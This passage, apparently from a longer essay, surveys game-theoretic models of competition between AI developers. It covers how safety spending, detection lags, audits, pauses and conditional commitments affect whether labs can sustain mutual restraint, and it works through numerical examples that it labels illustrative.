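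If tests are poor and the two products are very similar, a firm can learn whether its own product is safe by waiting to see whether its rival's causes harm. One firm's haste then makes the other more cautious. The firms can even release early less often than would be best for them jointly. These results depend on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe product after the first period, which may not be possible after a catastrophe. The firms also observe each other's releases and the consequences, but not each other's safety budgets.

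### Models in which safety investment is visible

The clearest examples of visible safety investment come from models of companies that work on the same product in turn, not from models of rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. The specialist sees how safe the system is before deciding how much to improve it, and the two share the revenue.

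A safety rule can lower safety in this model. Suppose that each company earns an amount equal to the final safety level, and that its cost is the square of the safety it adds. The specialist adds 0.5 whatever safety level it receives, so its effort is neither a complement to nor a substitute for the general-purpose company's. The general-purpose company also adds 0.5, and the product reaches a safety level of 1. A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9. The product already exceeds that level, but the general-purpose company can now add nothing and let the specialist do all the work. This raises the general-purpose company's payoff from 0.75 to 0.9. Final safety falls to 0.9, and the specialist's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.09.

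The requirement makes the two companies' efforts perfect substitutes, since the second must supply every unit of safety that the first omits. The same could happen between rivals if one lab promised to bring the field's total safety research up to a fixed level whatever the others did. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimum standards for both companies avoid the problem and can leave both better off. Each company must then do its part, much as it would under a matching commitment.

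The order of moves is the same in Tsoy's model. A provider of a language model first chooses how much to spend on safety, which benefits every company that uses the model. Those companies then decide how much to add. The two kinds of spending are substitutes because each company uses essentially the sum of its own safety data and the provider's. The provider may spend too little, since its fees don't capture the whole benefit. Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise safety investment, though strict ones reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

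Models of rival firms rarely let one firm respond to another's safety effort. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a recent paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. But the firms make this decision only once, so none can respond to another's safety budget.

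In the main model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate. The paper outlines a possible extension in which each player chooses how much to invest in safety research, and investing more speeds up its learning with diminishing returns. A player that invested more would then face a lower risk than its rival after the same delay. To predict how one lab responds to another's spending, the model would also have to specify when each player sees the other's investment and how much of what one learns the other can use.

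## How quickly must a breach be seen for mutual restraint to hold?

Under the trigger strategy in the opening section, known as a grim trigger, a developer that sees a breach races from then on. The threat to race is credible if racing is the best reply to a rival that races, because carrying it out is then in the developer's own interest. It deters cheating only if the rival discovers the breach soon enough, and with enough certainty, to cancel out what the cheater gained.

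### Restraint over many product generations

Suppose the two labs in the winner-only example, where extra safety makes a win more valuable but less likely, compete anew in each product generation. If a disaster happens, they lose only that generation's payoff. As before, each lab expects a payoff of 0.5 per generation if both are fully safe and 0.25 if restraint breaks down. A lab that secretly lowers its safety to 0.75 while its rival stays fully safe raises its expected payoff to 0.5625 and creates a 19% chance of disaster.

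How much the labs care about a later breakdown depends on their discount factor, *d*, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next generation. It reflects their impatience and, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains, the chance that the game ends before the next round. This chance could matter more than impatience in an AI race, because if the next generation might settle the contest for good, *d* is low even for patient labs.

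Let *L* be the number of generations that a cheater enjoys before its rival responds. The cheater gets 0.5625 in each of them and 0.25 in every generation after that. The discounted average is

0.5625(1 − *d*ᴸ) + 0.25*d*ᴸ.

Steady restraint gives an average payoff of 0.5, so cheating brings no gain if *d*ᴸ is at least 0.2, where *d* is the discount factor and *L* is the number of generations before the rival responds. With a discount factor of 0.8, restraint holds for lags of up to seven generations. At 0.5 it holds for up to two, and below 0.2 it fails even if the rival responds in the next generation.

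The labs can tolerate such long lags because cheating raises their payoff by only 0.0625 per generation, while a breakdown lowers it by 0.25. The condition is stricter in the first Prisoner's Dilemma in the opening section, where *d*ᴸ must be at least 0.42. At a discount factor of 0.8, the longest tolerable lag there is three rounds.

Lags that vary also cause confusion, because one lab may respond to a breach before the other knows it has been detected. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, show how players can deal with this by delaying their responses. If every report arrives by the end of the following generation, the labs can treat odd and even generations as two separate games. A breach in generation 3 then affects play only in generations 5, 7, 9 and so on, by which time both labs have the report. Each game works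 as if there were no lag, but with a discount factor of *d*² instead of *d*. With longer lags, the labs must divide play into more games and be more patient.

Sufficiently patient players can therefore support any outcome with the lag that they could support without it. For two players, Fudenberg and colleagues extend this approach to reports that may take arbitrarily long or occasionally never arrive, provided the reports that do arrive are almost always accurate. Each report must also include the date of the action. Otherwise, a lab that learns of a rival's unsafe training run can't tell whether the breach is new or one it has already punished. At a given level of patience, though, a lag can leave fewer equilibria. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) gives an example in which a fixed delay does so over a range of discount factors.

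### Audits that miss most breaches

Suppose instead that an audit reports at the end of each generation, but catches a cheater only with probability *q*. Cheating once gains 0.0625. If the audit catches it, the cheater loses 0.25 in every later generation, which is worth 0.25*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Restraint holds if

*q* ≥ 0.25(1 − *d*)/*d*.

At a discount factor of 0.8, an audit that catches one cheater in sixteen (6.25%) is enough.

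| Discount factor | Longest lag, if detection is certain | Lowest *q*, if detection is prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 generation | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 generations | 25% |
| 0.8 | 7 generations | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 15 generations | 2.8% |

These audit rates are low because the punishment never ends. They also assume that the audit is as likely to detect a small cut in safety as a large one. A lab that cuts its safety by *x* gains 0.5*x* − *x*², so a cut of 0.05 brings more than a third of the gain from a cut of 0.25. If the chance of detection is proportional to the size of the cut, small cuts are the hardest to deter. At a discount factor of 0.8, the audit must then have a 12.5% chance of detecting a cut of 0.25, twice the figure in the table. If the chance of detection falls faster than the size of the cut, some cuts are too small for the audit to deter, and the labs could reduce safety a little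 at a time.

### False alarms

An audit may also wrongly find that a lab has broken its word. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem in cartels whose members can see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a member has cheated by producing too much, or that demand is weak. In their model, members treat any price below an agreed level as a breach, compete hard for a fixed time and then return to restraint. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war is a response to weak demand. The members still have to respond to low prices, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

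In the labs' case, let *f* be the chance of a false audit alarm in a generation when both labs are fully safe, and *q* the chance of an alarm when one is cheating. If any alarm ends restraint for good, the lowest *q* that can sustain restraint rises by 1.25*f*. With a discount factor of 0.8, a 5% false-alarm rate raises this minimum from 6.25% to 12.5%.

That is still an easy standard to meet, but restraint no longer lasts. After 20 generations, there is a 64% chance that a false alarm has ended it, even though neither lab has cheated. A better audit lets the labs shorten the breakdown, as Green and Porter's cartels do, because it makes a cheater more likely to suffer one. The table keeps the 5% false-alarm rate and the discount factor of 0.8.

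| Chance of an alarm when a lab cheats | Shortest breakdown that deters cheating | Average payoff per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Permanent | 0.458 |
| 15% | 6 generations | 0.468 |
| 20% | 3 generations | 0.478 |
| 50% | 1 generation | 0.490 |

The labs' own payoffs improve only slightly from the top of the table to the bottom, but anyone else exposed to a disaster has much more at stake. After a permanent breakdown, half of all generations end in disaster, compared with about 2.4% in the long run when breakdowns last one generation.

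The labs must also decide how much evidence of a breach should trigger punishment. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that some of the best symmetric arrangements for Green and Porter's cartel use only two production levels, and each period's price determines which level comes next. David Pearce later explained that a milder punishment for a wider range of prices usually does worse because the wider range distinguishes good conduct from bad less well (reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986*, 2010).

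Suppose the labs adopt a stricter standard of evidence that detects a cheater only 10% of the time but raises a false alarm in just 0.5% of generations. Even if a breakdown is permanent, the average payoff is 0.495, higher than in any row of the table. The advantage comes from the low false alarm rate, and it would disappear if the true rate were much higher than the labs had believed.

These calculations also require each lab to know how much the other values the future. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines a stricter kind of equilibrium that does not depend on the exact discount factor. This requirement rules out more outcomes as monitoring gets worse.

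### When one successful breach is enough

In the repeated example, a lab that discovers a breach can always punish it, but a lab may also discover a breach too late to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This takes longer than six months because most of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and less of it spreads as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months, minus the time it needs to restart development, to discover the breach and respond.

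In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race. A country that breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does. Cheating no longer has a higher expected payoff than the pause once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This is about five times the 6.25% in the repeated example, partly because an undetected breach brings a lasting advantage instead of a gain in a single generation. Detection at this level gives limited protection if a country cheats anyway, because the breach would still succeed about 68% of the time.

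The time available to respond to a breach shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's capability changes. Gan assumes that computing power continues to double every six months, so a programme that restarts later advances faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breach would be adequate on the first day, but a year into the pause it would find the breach only after the follower had overtaken the leader.

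More frequent inspections could make up for the lost time, but the countries will pay for them only up to what they gain from the agreement. In the main example, they reach this limit after about 19 months. If the leader needs two months to restart, they reach it after about 11. Rivals closer in resources have less time from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

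The follower must also believe that the leader would restart after a breach. Gan's illustrative game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the wider scenario behind the paper puts it at 80%. At that level the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach, so monitoring cannot deter the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Gan chose the countries' payoffs without evidence to guide them, so none of these dates is a forecast. The model concerns a visible halt in capability research. With a promise about safety spending, too, prompt detection deters a breach only if the other side would respond to it.

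### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh released in September 2026, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits instead of taking away only one generation's payoff. The firms gain safety by slowing down rather than by spending money.

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate that may rise with the firm's distance from the threshold. Pacing means staying level with the threshold by developing at speed *g*.

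A firm with capability *A*ᵢ earns profits at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *A*ⱼ is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The firm discounts future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose first that the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. If both firms pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). If both race, profits grow at α − β but are exposed to the hazard. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate, so both firms prefer to race if λ is below that amount, which is the model's lower cutoff.

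The upper cutoff comes from the case where the rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows from 1 to *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth and saves nothing on the β term, because the rival is no slower than before. The leader gains a period of safety until the rival catches up, so slowing is worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard. If firms base their speeds only on the current capabilities and threshold, the two cutoffs create three regions.

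| Effective hazard | Is racing everywhere an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a constant hazard of 0.75, pacing from the threshold is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 0.4 to each firm, while racing is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ), or about 0.36. Both firms prefer to pace, but either will race if it expects the other to. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so the problem exists only because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits.

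Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm that starts slightly ahead and faces an effective hazard of 0.9. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing throughout, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start, so a unilateral slowdown is slightly less profitable.

### What a grim trigger can and cannot do

Firms can also base their speeds on the whole history of the race. Under a grim trigger, both firms pace until one departs from pacing, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this strategy supports permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers pacing to mutual racing at every point along the way. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival when the hazard is in this range.

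A firm can always secure at least its payoff from mutual racing by racing itself, so its rival can't threaten it with anything worse. Below the lower cutoff, where each firm prefers mutual racing to mutual pacing, even perfect and immediate observation therefore can't sustain permanent pacing.

Being able to respond to history does not always lead firms to choose safety. Suppose the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, and a firm's own development raises its profits faster than discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their value (α > *r* + λ). Fudenberg and Koh then find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing and both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms cooperate to raise their profits, and they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

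### The longest tolerable deployment lag

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's internal models stay hidden for a fixed time *L* until it deploys them. Only deployed models earn profits or create danger. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because neither firm can go faster than 1.

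Let Λₛ be the hazard that a racing firm has accumulated after racing for a time *s*. The value of secretly racing, measured from the date when it first affects profits, is

*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(*r* − α + β*g*)*s* − Λₛ) d*s* + exp(β(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫ from *L* to ∞ of exp(−(*r* − α + β)*s* − Λₛ) d*s*.

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. The factor in front of the second integral is the lasting benefit of the lead. *B*(*L*) increases with the lag. Fudenberg and Koh write *P*(0) for the value of pacing, which is 0.4 with the numbers above. Between the cutoffs, restraint can hold for lags up to the point where *B*(*L*) = *P*(0).

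With a constant hazard λ and the same numbers, the condition has a simple solution:

*L*\* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

| Hazard, λ | Longest tolerable lag, *L*\* |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of λ = 0.75, for example, secret racing is worth 0.36 with no detection lag and approaches 0.44 as the lag grows. It exceeds the 0.4 from pacing once the lag passes 0.27. More dangerous technology allows a longer lag because a firm that breaks away also endangers its own profits. Once λ reaches 1, pacing no longer depends on a threat, since a firm would not race against a pacing rival even if the rival never found out.

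How long the lags are in months depends on how long one unit of time in the model is. If one unit is a year, racing multiplies a firm's profits about sevenfold a year when its rival stands still, and lags of 0.27 and 0.61 are about three and seven months. If the firms instead discount profits at 30% a year, one unit is ten years, and the same lags are about 2.7 and 6.1 years. Nobody has estimated these parameters for real AI companies, so regulators can't use the model to decide how often to inspect them.

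Fudenberg and Koh conclude from their model that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal capabilities before deployment, for instance through an independent evaluator embedded in the company. Each firm would then learn of a breach sooner, so restraint would hold in more cases. The benefit is limited to the middle range of hazards, because restraint fails at any lag when the hazard is lower and holds at any lag when it is higher. Even in the middle range, if both firms start level with the threshold, both racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

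A firm can punish a breach without knowing exactly what the rival has been hiding. When the firm finally sees the breach, the rival's latest internal models are still secret, and the rival may be far ahead or only slightly ahead. In the middle range, racing is the best response in either case, as long as the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff.

### Limits of the model

The model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real labs might disagree about how much capability current safety research can support. If a lab raised its capability because it honestly believed the threshold had moved up, a more cautious rival would think it was cheating. The resulting race would start with a false alarm, like Green and Porter's price wars, but under a grim trigger it would never end. With a positive hazard, it would eventually lead to disaster.

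This version also assumes that hidden models are harmless until deployment. If internal use were already dangerous, a firm racing in secret would face the danger before it earned anything from its progress. That would probably make secret racing less attractive, but a rival could then be at risk from a breach it could not see.

In this model, the firms observe only each other's capability and can't change how fast the safety threshold rises. The tolerable lag therefore applies to hidden progress, not to hidden cuts in a safety budget. A lab that closed its safety team but kept to speed *g* would not break any agreement, and its rival would have no reason to respond.

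## Can better monitoring make restraint harder?

In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, faster news can do harm, whereas in the previous section learning of a breach sooner either helped restraint or made no difference. Two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good, and each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. Only development is dangerous, so the hazard rate, which depends on how advanced the leading technology is, drops to zero once both firms have stopped, while the profits continue. Stopping is the only kind of safety effort in the model, and a firm can learn only whether its rival has stopped.

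### Where the race ends when each firm sees the other

A firm that develops a little longer raises all its future profits but also risks losing them. If its rival has already stopped, the firm should continue as long as its own progress raises profits at a rate above the hazard rate. The ceiling on the race is the first point at which a firm that is level with its rival would want to stop if the rival made no further progress.

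If both firms can see each other stop, neither goes past this ceiling. A firm that stops at this level of risk knows that its rival will see this and stop too (see the opening section). If it continues instead, further progress isn't worth the risk even in the best case, where its rival stops anyway. The same holds for more than two firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will follow.

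The ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a market. When they are level, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 from a more valuable product and 0.5 from customers taken from the rival. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The firms reach the ceiling when the hazard rate reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units of time. By then the chance that a disaster has happened is 78%.

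If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose a much earlier one. When both advance together, neither takes customers from the other, so the only gain from advancing is the 0.3. They would both stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3, after one unit of time and with a 22% chance of disaster. In every equilibrium, the last firm to stop continues for at least 1.9 units, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this case, both firms continue to the ceiling.

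### When news of a stop is late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random lag, with arrival rate ω and an average lag of 1/ω. The news is always true, but until it arrives, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still developing. A firm that stops first loses ground during the lag and remains exposed to a disaster its rival may cause.

Their worked case uses the profit formula from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, with *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If a unit of time is a year, the firms discount profits at 10% a year, and a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. The hazard rate is above α from the start, so each firm would stop at once if it knew that the other had. (These values break a condition that Fudenberg and Koh state for this part of the model, that *r* exceed α − β, but the payoffs are finite without it.)

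| What happens | Payoff per unit of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* = 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) = 1.18 |
| One stops, the other never does | 1/(*r* + λ + β) = 0.74 for the one that stops |

A firm that stops first, against a rival that will stop when it hears the news, gets

0.74 + 9.26ω/(ω + 1.35).

This exceeds the 1.18 from racing once ω is above *r*α/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15. At lower rates, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster and another in which both stop at once. The critical rate is surprisingly low, corresponding to an average lag of 15 years. With that lag, the news would arrive before a disaster only one time in sixteen, but stopping first is still worth the risk because a mutual stop is worth so much more than a race.

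Above the critical rate, every equilibrium in this case ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will give in first. When news is fast, stopping second yields about 7.5/ω more than stopping first, while each unit of time that both keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5. Neither firm therefore has reason to hold out much longer than 1/ω, the average lag.

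More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that the race's expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most of order 1/ω, so doubling the speed of news roughly halves that limit. However, their proof applies only when news travels fast enough. In the worked case, ω must be above about 18, which means an average lag of less than three weeks.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would respond to a stop. Now suppose the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy" and the other "rational". A crazy firm might be run by people who don't believe in the danger. The firms' trust in each other is the odds that a rival is rational. Odds of 0.09, for example, mean a probability of about 8%.

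Rational firms can coordinate by stopping first or by stopping together. A firm that stops first does not know whether its rival will ever stop, and relies on the news of its own stop to make a rational rival stop too. Rational firms that stop together do so on a date when each expects the other to stop, without waiting for news.

How much trust each approach needs depends on how fast news arrives. At ω = 0.5, stopping together requires at least an 8.7% chance that the rival is rational, and stopping first requires at least 17.4%. Below 8.7%, neither requirement is met. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, only the requirement for stopping together is met, and above 17.4% both are.

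| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen when ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Nobody ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms stop together at once, or nobody ever stops |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop together at once, and certain ruin is no longer an equilibrium |

In the high-trust zone, two rational firms may still fail to stop if each waits for the other. Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on the probability of this, and this limit falls with the square of the odds. If each firm thinks the other has a 50% chance of being rational, the limit is about 4%.

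### Why faster news can break a joint stop

Two rational firms that plan to stop together are each tempted to keep racing until they hear that the other has actually stopped. They did not face this temptation when they were certain of each other.

In the worked case, the odds are 0.09, so a rival is about 11 times as likely to be the type that never stops. Against that type, a firm that stops gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. Waiting for proof avoids this loss. But if the rival has stopped, waiting prolongs the danger until the proof arrives, which causes a second loss of 5/(ω + 0.6). Stopping together can be sustained only if this second loss is at least 4.84, which is the first loss of 0.44 (before rounding) multiplied by the 11-to-1 odds.

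Faster news shortens the wait, which reduces the loss from waiting. When ω exceeds about 0.43, that loss falls below 4.84 and the joint stop breaks down.

Faster news has the opposite effect on stopping first, because a rational rival responds sooner. To justify the risk, the gain from stopping first against such a rival rather than racing must also be at least 4.84, and it reaches that level only when ω exceeds about 1.79.

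| News rate, ω | Average lag | Cost of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 5.56 | 1.25 | Rational firms stop together, or nobody stops |
| 1 | 1 year | 3.13 | 3.50 | Nobody ever stops |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.92 | 5.09 | A rational firm may stop first |

Between 0.43 and 1.79, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. A monitoring system that cut the average lag from three years to one would therefore remove the only equilibrium in which the firms stop. Another such equilibrium would exist only if the lag fell below seven months.

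This reversal occurs only within a narrow range of trust. In the worked case, each firm must put the chance that its rival is rational at between about 7% and 12%. If trust is lower, the firms could not have stopped together even with slow news. If it is higher, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails. The range moves up when the technology is less dangerous, because a mutual stop is then worth less compared with a race. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas give a range of about 34% to 42%. Nobody has measured how likely AI companies think their rivals are to respond to a stop, so it is unclear whether their estimates are near such a range.

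Even when stopping first is worthwhile, firms may not do it. At odds of 0.09 and ω = 2, Fudenberg and Koh's limit still allows two rational firms to race until disaster 90% of the time, or 30% even with instant news. The chance falls to zero only in equilibria where one firm leads and the other follows, so that the leader doesn't wait for the other to stop first.

### Does the result apply to safety spending?

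Waiting for proof is attractive in *Racing to Ruin* partly because a firm that stops can never restart, so it cannot punish a rival that keeps going. Under the trigger strategies in the previous section, a firm could punish a breach as soon as it saw one, so faster detection made cheating less attractive. The effect of monitoring depends on whether a firm can still punish its rival after restraining itself.

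A lab that raises its safety budget can usually cut it again. Suppose two labs agree to double their safety spending on the same day. With quick audits, either lab loses little by waiting for proof that the other has raised its spending. But the audits also reveal the delay sooner, and the lab that raised its spending can then reverse the increase. The result is therefore most relevant to steps that a lab can't reverse, such as destroying a model or publishing a valuable safety method.

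Reversibility also makes stopping first less risky. In the worked case, a firm that stops for good while its rival never stops loses 0.44. If it could resume after three months, it would lose only about 0.12. But Fudenberg and Koh caution that their ceiling no longer applies if firms can resume. Threats to restart could sustain a race past the ceiling or support a stop well before it.

The results also depend on how the danger arises. If the risk persists after development ends, stopping protects a firm only from further increases in the hazard rate. Neither firm then has a reason to stop when the hazard is severe but constant, as in the worked case. Fudenberg and Koh find that raising the hazard rate by the same amount everywhere prolongs the race, because firms that already live with a high risk have less to lose. The model omits safety spending, which could reduce this kind of danger.

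In the main model, a second firm close behind the leader does not add to the danger. If it did, development would become safer for one firm when the other stopped, and Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this might encourage the remaining firm to race for longer. Safety spending that protects everyone could have the same effect, as in the earlier shared-safety example, where one lab did less safety work when the other did more.

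### Raising safety in steps

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can only continue or stop, but safety spending can rise a little at a time, so neither side has to risk everything on a single move. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study how two players can build up cooperation when neither can ever reduce it. They suggest that Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), may have been the first to see that irreversible cooperation has to be gradual.

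A player who can't withdraw past cooperation can punish the other only by refusing to add more. If both moved straight to full cooperation, neither would have any more to withhold, so each would do better by letting the other cooperate alone. The players must therefore always leave some cooperation to add later.

In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. They do best together at a level of 1, where each gets 0.5 per period. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path on which both move equally starts at 0.4, then goes to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59. It approaches 0.8 but never reaches it. A larger first step would fail, because a player who stayed at zero would gain more from the other's step than from continuing along the path. The path gives each player an average payoff of 0.4 per period, which is 80% of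 what they would get at a level of 1.

If the players could freely reduce their cooperation, the threat to return to zero would let them start at the full level of 1 whenever the discount factor was at least 0.5. Lockwood and Thomas find that even a small amount of reversibility helps. It makes cheating more profitable, but it also allows a harsher punishment, and the second effect is larger. Two labs that trusted each other to respond to cuts could therefore raise safety spending in one step, and would need to go slowly only with measures they could not undo.

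Cooperation can also deepen because the parties would lose more by ending it. Chisik (1998) models trade agreements in which countries gradually specialise and invest in capacity that suits a particular partner. These sunk costs raise the penalty for a later breach, so the countries start with small tariff cuts and make larger ones over time. Safety spending would work this way only if labs came to depend on each other's cooperation, for example by relying on shared testing facilities instead of building their own.

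The players in Lockwood and Thomas's model know each other's payoffs, so they learn nothing about each other from the steps they take. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) asks when states can earn trust through costly signals. Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

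In the worked case, Kydd's condition suggests a way out of the low-trust zone. Suppose that a firm can pause and later resume, that its rival sees the pause at once, and that a rational rival will stop for good when the pause ends if it finds the pause convincing. Suppose also that all firms value profits in the same way, including those that never stop. A firm that never stops would gain little by tricking its rival into stopping, because it would itself keep racing towards disaster. At odds of 0.09, it would lose more from a pause of over about 24 days than it could expect to gain. A rational firm has much more to gain from a mutual stop, so a pause of up to nearly nine months would still be worthwhile for it.

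A five-week pause would therefore be convincing, but a two-week pause would not. The same trade-off applies to safety budgets. A small first increase limits what a lab can lose, but a lab that doesn't intend to continue can also easily afford it. The signal must also reach the rival in time. If news takes a year on average to reach the rival, the rival has only about a 10% chance of hearing about a five-week pause before it ends.

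## Which conditional commitments can sustain high safety?

A costly signal can convince a rival that a lab intends to be careful, but the lab can still change its mind later. A conditional commitment prevents this by fixing in advance what the lab will do in each case. Writers on public goods, climate agreements and AI have proposed four main forms, which require very different amounts of observation.

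| Promise | What someone must observe |
|---|---|
| Match a rival's effort | How much safety effort each side supplies |
| Act once enough others join | Who has joined, then whether each member keeps the terms |
| Keep to a common minimum | Whether each party is above or below the line |
| Act at a capability threshold | What the lab's own model can do, and whether the promised safeguards are in place |

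Matching needs the most information because it depends on how much safety effort rivals make. A capability threshold needs no information about rivals, so it is easy to adopt alone, but it includes no response to a rival who ignores it.

### Matching a rival's effort

The two invented examples from earlier show what a matching commitment could achieve. Without any commitment, labs A and B both choose a safety level of 0.5. Suppose B commits to matching A's safety level exactly, and A chooses first.

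When only the winner's safety counts, A's chance of winning is now 1/2 at every safety level, because B always matches A. A's payoff is *s*/2, so A chooses full safety. Each lab gets 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

When safety is shared, A's payoff becomes 2*s* − 1.5*s*², which is highest at *s* = 2/3. Total safety rises from 1 to 4/3, the best level for the two labs together, and each lab's payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.667.

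Both results depend on B keeping its word. In the winner-only example, suppose A expects a full match and chooses full safety, but B delivers only a fraction *m* of what it promised. A's payoff is then *m* − 0.5.

| Share of the promise delivered, *m* | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 6% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.56 | 19% |
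| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

The pledge leaves A no worse off only if *m* is at least 0.75. Foreseeing the shortfall doesn't help A. If it knew B would deliver half, it would choose a safety level of 0.5, B would supply 0.25, and A would get 0.125. In the shared-safety example, the threshold is about 0.83. Both thresholds come from the invented payoffs and are not estimates for real labs.

In the winner-only example, B does best by cutting its safety to 0.75, as a cheater did in the repeated version. This eliminates A's gain from the arrangement. B gains 0.0625, about 6% of the value of winning with a safe system. A $1 billion penalty that B was certain to pay would therefore deter it only if winning with a safe system were worth less than $16 billion.

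Commitments can be harder to sustain if the prize grows. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, rather than safety effort, but the same difficulty arises. A public promise can "tie hands" by creating a penalty for breaking it, but the penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive party would gain. A sum that seems large today might look trivial to a country enriched by powerful AI. Leaders and their aims also change, so the sincerity of those who made the promise may not count for much later.

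Liu (2014) raises a related doubt about countries that promise to match each other's contributions, since no higher authority can force them to contribute. Reaching the best possible outcome takes higher matching rates than improving on no agreement, and Liu considers the smaller improvement more realistic. In the winner-only example, a modest promise helps if it applies to increases in safety. If B promises to match three quarters of any safety A adds above 0.5, A chooses full safety and B supplies 0.875. A's payoff is then about 0.38 and B's about 0.55, both higher than with no pledge, and the chance of disaster is about 8%.

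### Where matching starts from

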